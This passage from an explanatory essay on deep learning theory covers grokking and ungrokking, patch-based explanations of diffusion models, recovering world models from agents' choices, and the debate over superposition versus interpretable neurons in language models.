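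The largest model's output predicted about as well as a program that looks only at the last three to five letters, although the model's middle layers held better information. Balcells and colleagues also chose machines that the models could predict well. They can't rule out that the overwriting worked only by changing the next-token part of the belief.

Even so, this prediction came before the experiments, which tested it on systems fairly close to those in use. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to agents that interact. Nobody can calculate what shape to look for in a network trained on real text, because nobody knows the hidden machine behind English.

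### Unlearning addition

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described a delay in how small transformers learn, which they called grokking. They trained the networks on arithmetic such as addition modulo a fixed number. If that number is 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. A network would get every training example right and nearly every new one wrong for a very long time, then quite suddenly get the new ones right too.

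In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples, as a competition between two circuits in the network. One circuit memorizes examples and forms quickly, while the other works out answers by a general method and forms slowly. Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, favors whichever circuit gives confident answers with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, but the general one does not.

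Suppose the general circuit costs 100 units of weight and memorizing costs 0.05 units per example. They break even at 2,000 examples. With more than that, weight decay slowly moves the network from memorizing to the general method, which is grokking. Two new effects should follow:

- If a network has already grokked and then continues training on fewer than 2,000 of the same examples, it should go back to memorizing and lose its accuracy on new ones. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking.
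- If a network trains on close to 2,000 examples, the circuits are about equally efficient, so it might generalize late and only partly. They called this semi-grokking.

"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" predicted two effects: ungrokking, in which a network that has learned to generalize loses that ability when trained further on too little data, and semi-grokking, in which delayed generalization reaches only partial test accuracy. Both appeared in one-layer transformers doing addition modulo 113, though semi-grokking appeared only in some runs near the break-even point, the amount of training data at which weight decay penalizes memorizing and generalizing equally. The paper also correctly predicted that stronger weight decay wouldn't move this point, because it raises both penalties in the same proportion.

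Ungrokking is a particularly good prediction because few people would have expected it without the theory. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but here the network was given no new data. The theory doesn't give the value of the break-even point, which Varma and colleagues had to find by experiment. It also can't explain every case of grokking. Later in 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues produced grokking without weight decay, which they explained as a late switch from the kernel-like training of very wide networks to feature learning.

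### Patchwork images

An image diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The best possible noise remover for a given training set has an exact formula, which averages the training images, weighting each by how well it fits the noisy picture. A model that used this formula could only reproduce its training images. Real models produce new images, so they must depart from the formula in some useful way.

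In late 2024 Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli proposed that the shortfall comes from two limits on convolutional networks, a common design for image models. The network decides each pixel by looking only at a patch around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. The best noise remover that obeys both limits estimates a pixel as

$$\hat{x} = \sum_p w_p\, c_p \qquad w_p \propto e^{-|q-p|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

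where $q$ is the noisy patch around the pixel, $p$ runs over all patches from anywhere in any training image, $c_p$ is the middle pixel of that patch, and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise.

Suppose there are only two training images, one all white and one all black. The ideal noise remover always ends at one of them. The limited one moves each pixel toward the majority color in its patch. A picture that is white on the left and black on the right can then remain unchanged. If patches are three by three pixels, the patch around a white pixel at the border has six white pixels and three black ones, so that pixel stays white. The model has made a new picture by combining pieces that each match some training image.

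Kamb and Ganguli started the formula and the trained networks from the same noise and compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. On four collections of small images (digits, clothes, faces and CIFAR-10), the median $r^2$ between the two sets of results was between 0.94 and 0.96. The formula also explains why such networks draw shirts with three sleeves. Distant parts of the image no longer influence one another by the time the networks add fine detail.

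Few theories of deep learning predict individual outputs this well, but this one depends partly on trained networks, which were used to estimate the patch size at each noise level. In 2025 Artem Lukoianov and colleagues argued that networks rely on nearby pixels more because of the statistics of images than because of their convolutional design. A formula based on those statistics matched trained networks better.

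The formula matches a network less closely when the network has attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence each other. For one such network, the median $r^2$ on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77, and its pictures tended to show recognizable objects where the formula gave a jumble of parts. Today's large image generators rely heavily on attention and also follow written descriptions, so the theory leaves out much of what makes them useful.

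### Recovering a map from an agent's choices

Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a model of its environment. They recover the model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose pressing a button sometimes opens a door. The agent has to press it 100 times and can pick one of two goals: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. If the agent switches from the second goal to the first when $k$ reaches about 30, it is acting as though the door opens about 30% of the time.

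If the true probability is $P$, the goals have up to $n$ steps and the agent's success rate is never more than a fraction $\delta$ below the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and a perfect agent, this is 0.07 at 101 steps and 0.007 at 10,001 steps. They also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have such a model.

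The theorem shows that the agent's choices determine the probabilities, but the same would be true of a gigantic table listing the right action for every goal. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a map that researchers could find in the network's vectors, as they did with the Othello player.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in simulated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed badly at some goals, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. This setting is very different from that of a language model. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and that the rules never change, and the test would need an agent that reliably handles goals hundreds of steps long.

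### Cats, cars and neurons

The superposition hypothesis started from the observation that a neuron (a single hidden unit) in the image network InceptionV1 responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic offered an explanation based on a kind of toy network that was later used to test learning coefficients.

Suppose a network must store five features in two numbers. It can give each feature its own direction, like the five arms of a star, but the directions overlap, so features that are active together get confused. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together 81% of the time, and the network does better to keep two features and drop the rest. If each is active 1% of the time, two or more are active together only about once in a thousand cases, and storing all five is worth the rare mistake. In some toy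 networks, single neurons came to respond to several unrelated features.

Language involves a huge number of rarely used concepts, so many researchers expected language models to represent several of them with the same neuron. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding." Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to separate these mixed features.

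In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the original evidence had been misread. In 2019 Cammarata had helped find an early example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay reinterprets it as ordinary generalization. The cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an article in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activations separately. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

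The most direct test of the toy models came from changing the size of a network. Toy models suggest that a smaller network will pack unrelated things together. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones used broader categories instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car.

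*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author, so it looks like a mixture only when judged by what makes it fire. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

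### What the neuron findings refute

These results are strong evidence against the belief that neurons in language models are mostly arbitrary mixtures. They also weaken the case for always training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, before studying the first. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's workings can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders.

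Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much weak activations matter by switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons on each pass through a 35-billion-parameter model. The loss rose by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues call the effects modest, but by Hoffmann's formula the loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla was about the same size. They also accept that some neurons have unrelated jobs.

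inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Anyone who wanted to explain a single prediction that way would have a lot of neurons to read, however clear each one was. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that facts are spread over many neurons, though usually ones with related meanings.

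Superposition could still be common elsewhere in the network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* pointed out that neurons can respond to unrelated things without superposition. Superposition can also occur without such neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. Some overlap in the residual stream is unavoidable. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers can't give every token a direction at right angles to all the others.

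The toy models' mathematics is also unaffected, because it shows what a network gains by overlapping features when it has too little room. The doubtful assumption was that neurons in real networks are that short of room. The superposition explanation of scaling laws doesn't depend on this assumption, because it concerns the width of the residual stream.
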